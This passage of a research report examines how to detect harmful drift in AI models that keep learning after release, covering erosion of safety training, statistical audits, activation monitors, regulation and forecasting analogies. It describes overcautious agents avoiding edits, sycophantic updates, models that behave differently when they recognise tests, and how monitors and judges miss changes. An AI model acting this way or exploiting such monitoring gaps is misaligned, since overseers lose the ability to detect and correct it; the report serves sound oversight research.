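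Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the number of tokens it can process before the problem appears by about 1.8. The formula predicts that the problem will appear after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are extrapolations, as the 7-billion-parameter model would be 22 times larger than any in the experiment. The measured effects were also fairly small.

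Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so changing data can't be the only cause. Dormant units don't fully explain the loss either. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant, but in another model the number of dormant units stopped rising while learning kept getting worse. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to an agent like Composer, which learns from rewards instead of from large amounts of new text.

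### Safety training that wears off

When a network learns something new, it may lose what it learned earlier, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A model can lose its training to refuse harmful requests as well as its skills. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on four harmless datasets, one after another: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension.

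Before any fine-tuning, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded with Qwen2.5 and 3.2% with Llama 3.1. Averaged over the four stages of training, the rates were 36.7% and 44.2%. For Qwen3, a newer model, the average was 16.6%. Bach and colleagues had put the general instructions first partly to make the models refuse less often, so they intended some of the increase, but probably not one this large. Skills also declined, with Qwen3's mathematics score falling by 32.5 percentage points after training on the medical questions.

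Some examples did much more damage than others. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on the 20% of the general instructions that would change its weights most, 18.4% of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on 20% from the middle of the range. The damaging examples were harmless in content. Many were questions with very short answers, whereas the model usually gave long ones. Training it to give shorter answers required large changes to the weights, which also moved the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

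This is drift by the definition used for forecasting systems, because the model's behaviour changes in a way nobody intended. But the mechanism is more like the false correlations in a small ensemble, which let a thermometer in St Andrews shift the forecast for Sydney. The medical questions contain no information about when to refuse, but training on them changes weights that refusals also depend on, and nothing in the training data reverses that change. Localization would be hard to apply here, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between medicine and refusal in a network's weights. A standard method that protects the weights most important to earlier learning cut the average for Qwen2.5 from 36.7% to 17.4%, but for Llama 3.1 only from 44.2% to 40.2%.

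This kind of drift can be sudden. Bach and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's refusals persisted after small changes to its weights, then collapsed when the weights changed slightly more. A model could therefore pass its safety tests after several rounds of training and fail them badly after another round no larger than the others.

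## How can an auditor tell that a learning model has changed?

An auditor can put the same questions to the current version of a learning model and to a *frozen reference*, a version kept unchanged for comparison. The answers will differ even if the model has learned nothing in between, because language models generate text partly at random. The auditor also needs thousands of answers labeled as acceptable or not. Another AI model, called the judge, usually does the labeling, and it makes mistakes.

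Suppose the judge labels 4 of 1,000 answers from the reference as misaligned (deceptive or harmful, for example) and 9 of 1,000 from the current version. The rate has more than doubled, but if the auditor took two sets of 1,000 answers from the reference alone, the numbers labeled misaligned would differ by five or more about 11% of the time.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same two rates and estimates that telling them apart takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. The standard formula is

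answers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / difference²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, known as 80% power. V is the variance of a single yes-or-no result, p × (1 − p) for a rate p, so V₁ is 0.0040 and V₂ is 0.0089. The squared difference between the rates is 0.000025, so the formula gives about 4,050 answers per version. With only 1,000 per version, the auditor would miss the change about 70% of the time.

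Judge errors further increase the number of answers the auditor needs, even if the judge treats both versions alike. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers, the measured rates become about 0.9% and 1.4%. The difference is almost the same as before, but the extra flags add noise, so the auditor needs about 7,200 answers per version.

The answers also have to be independent, and answers to several wordings of one question are not. In Kaplan's data, this dependence multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar problem in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where ignoring the grouping made the error bars three times too narrow. One well-known misalignment test has only eight questions. Asking each of them 500 times would measure a model's answers to those eight precisely but reveal little about how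 it would answer other questions.

### Asking both versions the same questions

If each version gets its own random set of questions, one may look worse only because its set was harder. Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing their scores question by question, which removes most of the effect of difficulty. The model's answers still vary randomly, but an auditor can reduce the effect of this by asking each question many times and averaging the scores.

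Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated what this gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Compare the two overall scores | 11 points |
| Compare question by question | 8 points |
| Compare question by question, averaging many answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing helps less with rare failures. If every question has the same 0.4% chance of a misaligned answer, pairing has no differences in difficulty to cancel out, and the auditor still needs about 4,050 answers. The auditor would then do better to look for questions on which a change in the model would shift the results by several percentage points instead of half a point.

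### Testing every checkpoint

If Composer produced a new checkpoint every five hours, it would go through about 33 a week. An auditor who tested each one at the 5% level would have an 82% chance of at least one false alarm a week even if nothing changed, assuming the tests were independent. Testing at the 0.15% level would bring that chance back to 5%, but telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would then take about 8,300 answers per version.

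Repeating a test as data come in also makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common monitoring test after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare two versions of a model using a test that an auditor can check as often as they like. In effect, the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets, before each batch of answers, on how the two versions' scores will differ. If the versions behave alike, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so the auditor raises the alarm at 20 units. The auditor can set a tolerance to ignore differences too small to matter.

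To try out the test, Richter and colleagues trained away the safety behaviour of three models, saved ten checkpoints of each, and scored the checkpoints' answers for toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. An outside regulator could run the test because it needs only an API, the interface customers use to send a model questions and receive answers.

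### Checking the measurement against known changes

Kaplan argues that behavioural tests need the same checks as a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading twice and the right reading for a known weight. The test questions come in three groups, or batteries:

- **Self-interest:** does the model decline resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
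- **Oversight:** does it accept that its operator may stop or modify it? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- **Harmful requests:** does it refuse them? (35 questions, one wording each)

Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B does not.

For the first check, each version answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the measured differences averaged 0.6 percentage points and were typically about 3 points in size, regardless of sign. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

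When the judge rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2–16% of the noise in the main comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a more consistent judge would. Rescoring doesn't detect errors that the judge makes every time.

For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Every version had the same amount of training, so only the harmful share differed. Kaplan compared these versions with one trained only on correct answers.

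The smallest self-interest shift that Kaplan's method would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. This threshold was roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. For harmful requests, the threshold was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these thresholds would take four times as many questions.

### Reasoning that masks a change

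The table gives the change in how often each model gave the aligned answer on self-interest, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training data was harmful, but the same weights showed a steadily growing shift with reasoning off. Medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training data was harmful, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

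In a separate run at 75% harmful, just 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the end, reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, seemed to remove about a third of the shift, though that result is less certain. The model rarely reasoned its way to a bad plan and then gave a good answer (under 2% of replies).

Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. If the first explanation is right, an agent that learns from whole sessions, including its own reasoning, might show the change whether or not it reasons before answering.

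The masking protects users only while reasoning is on, and operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, so an audit should test the model with reasoning both on and off. The result comes from one small reasoning model, with a single training run at most doses, so it isn't clear how far it applies to larger models.

### A single score can hide the change

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of questions covering seven kinds of behaviour. The version trained only on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, well within the noise, but its scores worsened by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight.

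Reporting each kind of behaviour separately solves this but brings back the problem of repeated tests. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. If an auditor singles out the battery whose score moved most, that score will also tend to exaggerate the change. When Kaplan wrote new questions for the two batteries whose scores had moved, the self-interest shift was 12 points instead of 18.

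The choice of reference can also hide a change. Training on correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points (with reasoning off) and Llama's by 19 points. This is the loss of safety training that Bach and colleagues measured. An auditor would miss it by comparing the version trained on harmful advice only with the version trained on correct advice, and not with the original model. That comparison shows what the harmful data did, but an auditor of a learning model wants to know the total change since somebody approved it, so the reference should be the approved version.

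### Looking inside the network

A developer can also look for change in a model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a *persona vector* as the difference between the average activations for text that shows a trait and text that doesn't. A monitor can measure how far training has moved the model in the direction of that vector.

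Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor from seven such directions. They chose honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. It works in three steps:

1. Before training, they give the model instructions that express or contradict each trait, and calculate the seven directions from its activations.
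2. At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation has moved in each direction.
3. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs with known outcomes, converts the seven distances into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flags any checkpoint with a prediction above 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from training data not used to develop it. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. A monitor that used a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones.

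It gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the model's answers crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer resources than the full set of questions, so a developer can run it on every checkpoint and save the full set for those it flags.

The monitor needs access to activations, which an outside auditor with only an API doesn't have. It also has to be fitted to data from earlier training runs that went wrong, and it doesn't transfer reliably to other models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues refitted it with data from that model, after which it missed 16.4%. They tested it only on models trained on example answers, and leave open whether it works with reinforcement learning, the method Composer uses.

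#### Where activations and behaviour disagree

Kaplan used the same code to read the activations of the models trained on medical advice. On Llama, the readings and the behaviour changed together. When 75% of the data was harmful, Qwen's power-seeking reading and its behaviour with reasoning off had each made 71% of their full shift, but its answers with reasoning on had hardly changed.

The readings also moved after harmless training. When Kaplan trained Qwen only on correct advice, the model's power-seeking reading moved about twice as far as the extra shift that harmful advice caused, yet its answers showed no more self-interest. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point could differ by about 20% of the full shift. A large reading is therefore good evidence that training has changed a model, but weak evidence that the change is harmful unless the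 auditor can compare it with a reading from a similar harmless run.

### When the model recognises the test

All behavioural audits assume that a model acts in a test as it does in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked, the results don't show how often models make this distinction unprompted.

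Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to tell whether it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the activations of six open models differed between tests and ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign that the model recognized a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a gap in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another that found little effect when models said they were being tested. But OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator,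 tested before release. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't consider the result strong evidence. According to Heidari and colleagues, Apollo declined to give an assessment.

If two versions of a model both behave well whenever they recognise a test, an auditor comparing them will measure no change, however much their behaviour differs in real use. If training makes the model better at recognising tests, the audit could even show an improvement.

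Kaplan's questions looked like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, but answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests shifted no more or less than answers to the others. This makes it less likely that recognizing the tests distorted the results, but Kaplan didn't test a model that deliberately hides a change.

More realistic questions should help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that simulated deployment predicts how often a model will misbehave in real use better than ordinary test sets do, partly because those sets may be too narrow. For a model that learns from live use, an auditor could replay the same real requests to the reference and current versions, which would keep the benefit of pairing. But old conversations also contain an earlier model's replies. Li and colleagues found that a conversation seemed more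 or less real depending on which model wrote it, and that regenerating the most recent messages didn't remove the effect.

### Judges that are weaker, or that change

A judge less capable than the model it assesses may misunderstand some answers. Kaplan replies that detecting change requires only a consistent judge, because any bias that affects both versions equally cancels in the comparison. This is mostly right, but the judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. The bias can also become unequal if the model has learned to write more persuasive excuses, because a weak judge may then accept more bad answers from the new version than from the old one.

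The judge can change as well. Many auditors use a judge through another company's API, and that company can update the judge without notice. A drop in scores could then come from a change in the model or in the judge, just as a nonzero average innovation could come from the instrument or the forecast.

Li's method in *Who Drifted* works like an anchor observation. People label a fixed set of answers once, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. The audited system can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores move relative to the human labels, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off alarms about the system, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.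 The other 10 runs show the main difficulty. If the fixed answers don't reveal the judge's change soon after the main alarm goes off, the change is wrongly attributed to the system.

### When the reference goes out of date

Comparing each checkpoint with the one before keeps the reference recent but misses slow drift. If the share of aligned answers fell by 0.1 points per checkpoint, a test that can only detect drops of at least 3 points would miss the change between consecutive checkpoints. The same test could detect the drift against a frozen reference after 30 checkpoints, or about six days on Composer's fastest schedule.

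The auditor has to be able to rerun the reference version, because its stored answers may have come from a different server. Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest shift the test could detect. Running both versions on the same server avoids this problem. Stored answers are still useful if a better judge becomes available, because the judge can score old and new answers together.

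A frozen reference also becomes less useful over time, because the right answer to a question can change and test questions may end up in the live data that the model learns from. Replacing the reference with a recent version solves neither problem, and later comparisons will miss all the drift that happened before that version. An auditor who has to replace the reference can at least test the old and new ones side by side and record how much they differ. How much total change to allow is a separate decision.

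Another weakness of an activation monitor is that it measures movement from its starting point. When Nghiem and colleagues started training from models that were already misaligned, monitors calibrated on a clean model failed to detect the problem, and recalibrating them did not make them comparably reliable.

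## What do the rules require of AI that keeps learning?

Although an auditor can choose which version of a model to use as the reference, most product law fixes it as the version that the regulator examined and approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again.

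Approving a fixed version of a device doesn't work well when the device keeps learning. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA pointed out that such a device may come to respond to the same input differently from the version the agency cleared. Requiring a new application for every update would mean about 1,750 applications a year for a device on Composer's five-hour schedule, but if updates never needed one, the approval would soon describe a version no longer in use. As a compromise, the United States and the European Union both let developers describe future changes in advance and get that description approved.

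### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A *predetermined change control plan* lists the changes that a manufacturer intends to make to a device after it goes on sale. The manufacturer submits the plan with the application for the device, and FDA reviews them together. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA's advice on how to write them isn't binding, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three parts of the earlier version, which FDA (2024) issued under the same title:

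1. A description of each planned change, including how often it will happen, whether people or software will make it, and whether it will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals.
2. A protocol for making and testing the change. It covers the data, the retraining, the results that the new version must achieve, and how users will learn about the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

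The manufacturer can then make a listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests. If the version fails and the manufacturer can't fix the cause, the change doesn't go ahead. The plan can't give the device a new intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. Small changes that never needed FDA's permission still don't, but the manufacturer has to document them. The 2025 version of the guidance also includes a flowchart for these decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

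FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that plans are optional. But if a manufacturer has a plan and departs from it, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original device's. If retraining achieves this, the manufacturer can release the new version. But if the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan included no way of testing it.

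The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version it replaces. Comparing it only with the version it replaces would miss slow drift across many updates.

Testing may limit the speed of learning more than the law does. FDA leaves the numbers in its example blank, so suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies, and the test should pass an unchanged device 80% of the time but one that is 2 percentage points worse only 5% of the time. By a formula like the auditor's, the test would need about 2,800 patients who really became unstable for each version, or fewer if both versions analyse the same patients. No manufacturer could collect that many every five hours. Reusing old test patients saves time, but developers gradually learn what is in the test, and FDA asks how they will prevent this from distorting the results.

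### Has FDA authorised a device that learns by itself?

The FDA guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". The agency is willing to consider plans that include these changes, and suggests limiting what they can do. Similarly, ECMWF staff set the form of a bias correction and let the program estimate the numbers in it.

There is little sign that any such device is in use. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change by themselves. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) still described them as "generally locked after authorization", which allows for exceptions, but neither source names one. Plans of any kind are also rare. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices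 authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, is an example of a plan in use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained a locked model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This process is much closer to an ECMWF release than to an assimilation cycle. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorised plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

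### Systems that "continue to learn" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose disease. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Providers can assess some systems themselves, but most AI medical devices need an outside assessor.

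A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines it as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Even a large change to the weights isn't substantial if it does neither. The provider of a learning system therefore has to test each update, as an auditor would, to find out whether it affects compliance.

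Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and included them in the technical documents for the first assessment. This resembles FDA's plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define the changes. A provider could write "The model will retrain monthly and detect at least 88% of cases", which would be easy to check, or "The model will improve with use", which would permit almost anything. An assessor would probably reject the second, but the Act sets no clear line between the two.

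Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The provider must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on lung scans, doctors tend to agree with the marks, and the program learns from the doctors' conclusions. If it overlooks a certain kind of tumour, some doctors will overlook it too, and the new data will seem to confirm the program's mistake.

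The refund agent was in a loop of this kind, since its refunds earned high ratings that then went into its memory. It is less clear that the article would cover Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing code, even if Composer were a high-risk system, because the main fault there was in the reward.

Under Article 72, providers must also monitor their systems after sale. They must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies.

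#### Deciding what counts as a failure

US monitoring relies heavily on reports of harm, which are poor at detecting drift. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 such reports on AI devices, which found that a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release.

Afdideh and colleagues also point out that neither the American nor the European rules specify which results should trigger an update or a return to an older version. Their program, AEGIS, makes these decisions using thresholds that its operators set in advance. It approves each retrained model, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. A separate alarm goes off if the version in use is at risk.

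One test of AEGIS used a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One retrained version detected 70.2% of cases, which was above the 66% minimum but 2.1 points below the original version, so AEGIS sent it for review. The version just before it had detected 80.9%, although with more false alarms, so detection had fallen 10.7 points since the last update, much more than the 2.1-point drop from the original.

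With batches of at least 500 patients, AEGIS also detected every time that the patients came from a different hospital, and it raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital. But it only checks whether the patients' data look different. If the same symptoms began to indicate a different illness, this check could miss it.

### When the EU duties begin

An amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

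| Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control |
| August 2, 2028 | AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. For a system that keeps learning, it isn't obvious whether new weights count as a change in design.

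The duties for medical devices may also change before 2028. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the amendment lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to decide on the details.

For now, a medical device has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's device law, which has no equivalent of the exception in Article 43. A change that the provider planned under the AI Act could therefore still require a new assessment under device law. Freyer and colleagues report that manufacturers often sell a fixed model because of the cost of reassessment. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to device law, but legislators were still negotiating the proposal in August 2026.

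In 2023, the Canadian and British device regulators joined FDA in publishing principles for such plans. The principles require changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. Newer guidance from an international forum of device regulators treats how a manufacturer manages software changes as part of a device's risk. Freyer and colleagues criticise the EU proposal for basing its risk classes on the forum's older guidance from 2014.

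### Rules written for finished models

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product and may not work for one that changes in use. An audit before release can't detect a dangerous ability that the model acquires later, for example in a customer's laboratory. Under some laws, whether a model is regulated also depends on the computing power used to train it, which becomes a worse guide if models keep learning afterwards. Regulating the company instead of the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because important changes may happen after the model has left the company's control.

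Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to regulate how developers allow their models to change, and the FDA plan and Article 43 already do that for the systems they cover. But they work only for changes that somebody can describe in advance. Freyer and colleagues conclude that change control plans do not accommodate open-ended learning, which is the case that worries Wilf-Townsend. In the intensive care example, nobody had planned for the software to predict emergencies, but the manufacturer noticed the new ability and wanted to advertise it. An unplanned ability that nobody noticed would not lead to a new submission.

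How computing power is counted depends partly on how a law is worded. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, counts the computing power a developer uses for later training as well as for the original run. This would include the developer's own updates from live use, but not necessarily learning on a customer's computers.

Wilf-Townsend also asks who is liable when control is shared. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. If the tool sets prices for life or health insurance, it is high-risk under the AI Act, and the software company would probably count as its provider. Anyone else who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. It is unclear whether the agent "makes" a modification just by using the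 tool, and an agent could hardly carry out the conformity assessment required of a provider.

Tracing responsibility for changes to a model is less of a problem while developers control the training. Cursor trains its Composer model centrally and gives its users the same checkpoints, so it is clear who made each change. Cursor is exploring separate versions for each organisation, which would make responsibility harder to trace if customers also influenced the training.

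Neither regime's rules on planned changes would normally apply to Composer, because it isn't a medical device and writing software isn't one of the high-risk uses in the AI Act. The same is true of ChatGPT in ordinary conversation, so OpenAI could have released its sycophantic update without either kind of approval.

The rules also have a gap around stored memory. FDA defines continuous learning as automatic changes to the AI model, a definition that fits new weights better than new notes in a file. The AI Act covers changes to the whole system, so it could more easily include memory, but a provider would struggle to list in advance what an agent will write down. Freyer and colleagues also mention medical agents that consult databases such as PubMed, a catalogue of medical research. These agents' answers can change whenever someone updates the database, even if the provider changes nothing.

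## Which forecasting practices carry over to learning AI agents?

The FDA and the EU both largely leave developers to work out how to detect a bad update. Weather forecasting centres have been detecting bad updates for decades, and most of their methods have some counterpart in AI. The last column of the table shows which methods people have tried on AI systems and which are only inferred from weather forecasting.

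| Forecasting practice | Counterpart for a learning agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logging innovations | Record what the agent expected and what happened | Partly in use |
| Separate limits for sudden and slow change | Compare each version with the one before and with the approved one | Tested on medical software; an inference for agents |
| Anchor observations | Cases that people have judged and that stay out of training | Tested on AI judges; an inference for agents |
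| Running old and new versions side by side | A frozen reference that gets the same requests | Partly in use |
| Blocking a faulty source | Quarantine for sessions, ratings or memories | Proposed, with little evidence on repair |
| Limiting the gain | A limit on how far updates can move the model | Tested, with mixed results |
| Rerunning archived data | Retraining from the last good checkpoint | Inference |

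### Logging what the agent expected

An innovation requires a prediction made before the reading arrives, and most agents act without stating one. A developer could have the agent state, before each edit, how likely the user is to keep it, while a separate program records what the user does.

Cursor's Tab comes close to this. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next action and shows the prediction only when it is confident enough. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept. The same data could also be used to monitor the model, as forecasters do with innovations (the differences between observations and forecasts), though this is an inference.

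Suppose a coding agent gives each of 1,000 edits a 90% chance of surviving, and users keep only 820. That is 8 percentage points below the forecast, and chance would typically explain a difference of only about 1 point, so either the agent has become overconfident or its users have become harder to please. If the shortfall occurs in only one programming language, staff can start investigating there.

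They also need to know which weights and memories the agent was using. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which Fazl Barez wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes mandatory logs of what a model has learned in use, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed.

An agent can predict accurately and still behave badly. If it flatters users because it correctly expects them to like flattery, there is no prediction error to log. Variational bias correction had a similar weakness, because its residuals almost vanished even when it had corrected the wrong source.

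### Two limits and a set of anchors

ECMWF has one set of limits for sudden changes and another for slow drift. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set. The tester counts how often the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person, differs between the new version and the previous one.

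*RADE* notes that this count misses changes in an answer's content if its type stays the same. The count must also allow for randomness. If an agent asks a clarifying question on a random 5% of requests and edits code on the rest, two runs of the same version will differ on 9.5% of requests.

Suppose a coding agent gets new weights every six hours and develops Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. Staff see more questions in live use, but users' requests may have become vaguer. To tell these explanations apart, engineers use 400 anchors, which are old requests they picked before the first release because they were clear enough for an immediate edit. The anchors stay out of training, and both the approved version and every new version answer them.

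Suppose the approved version asks a question on 5% of the anchors and each update adds 0.25 points:

| Day | Updates | Questions on clear requests | Change since previous version | Change since approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 8% | 0.25 | 3 |
| 6 | 24 | 11% | 0.25 | 6 |
| 10 | 40 | 15% | 0.25 | 10 |

With 400 requests, chance alone typically makes two identical versions differ by about 1.5 points, so a limit of 6 points would rarely cause a false alarm, even with 28 tests a week. The change since the approved version would exceed that limit around the sixth day, although the change since the previous version would almost never exceed it here. Checking the change since the previous version is still worthwhile, because it would catch an update that broke something outright.

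If the agent responds differently to the same requests, it must have changed. Adding 200 anchor requests that are too vague to act on would help show whether the change is bad. If the agent asks more questions only about the vague requests, it has improved. If two engineers each spent five minutes on every request, the 600 requests would take 100 hours in total, which is reasonable for an agent with many users.

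In forecasting, anchors also pull the analysis towards the truth. Cases kept out of an AI agent's training can only show that something is wrong, and somebody then has to find the cause. Developers may be tempted to use the same cases both to correct the agent and to check it. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a product that feeds records of live use, experts' annotations and test results to an optimizer, which proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. The optimizer was still in preview in November 2026. Its users would have to withhold some of the experts' annotations from it to have anchors.

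Anchors also cover only what somebody thought to test. Nobody would have had an anchor for how often a model talks about goblins, but *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, mentions a model that started talking about them more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality.

### Running the old version beside the new one

A frozen reference would probably have revealed the goblins, because a program could have compared the words the two versions used in reply to the same requests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends testing updates on real traffic in one of two ways. In a *shadow* release, the new version receives real requests but users don't see its answers. In a *canary* release, a small share of users gets the new version. Either way, the developer sets rules in advance for accepting or reverting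 the update.

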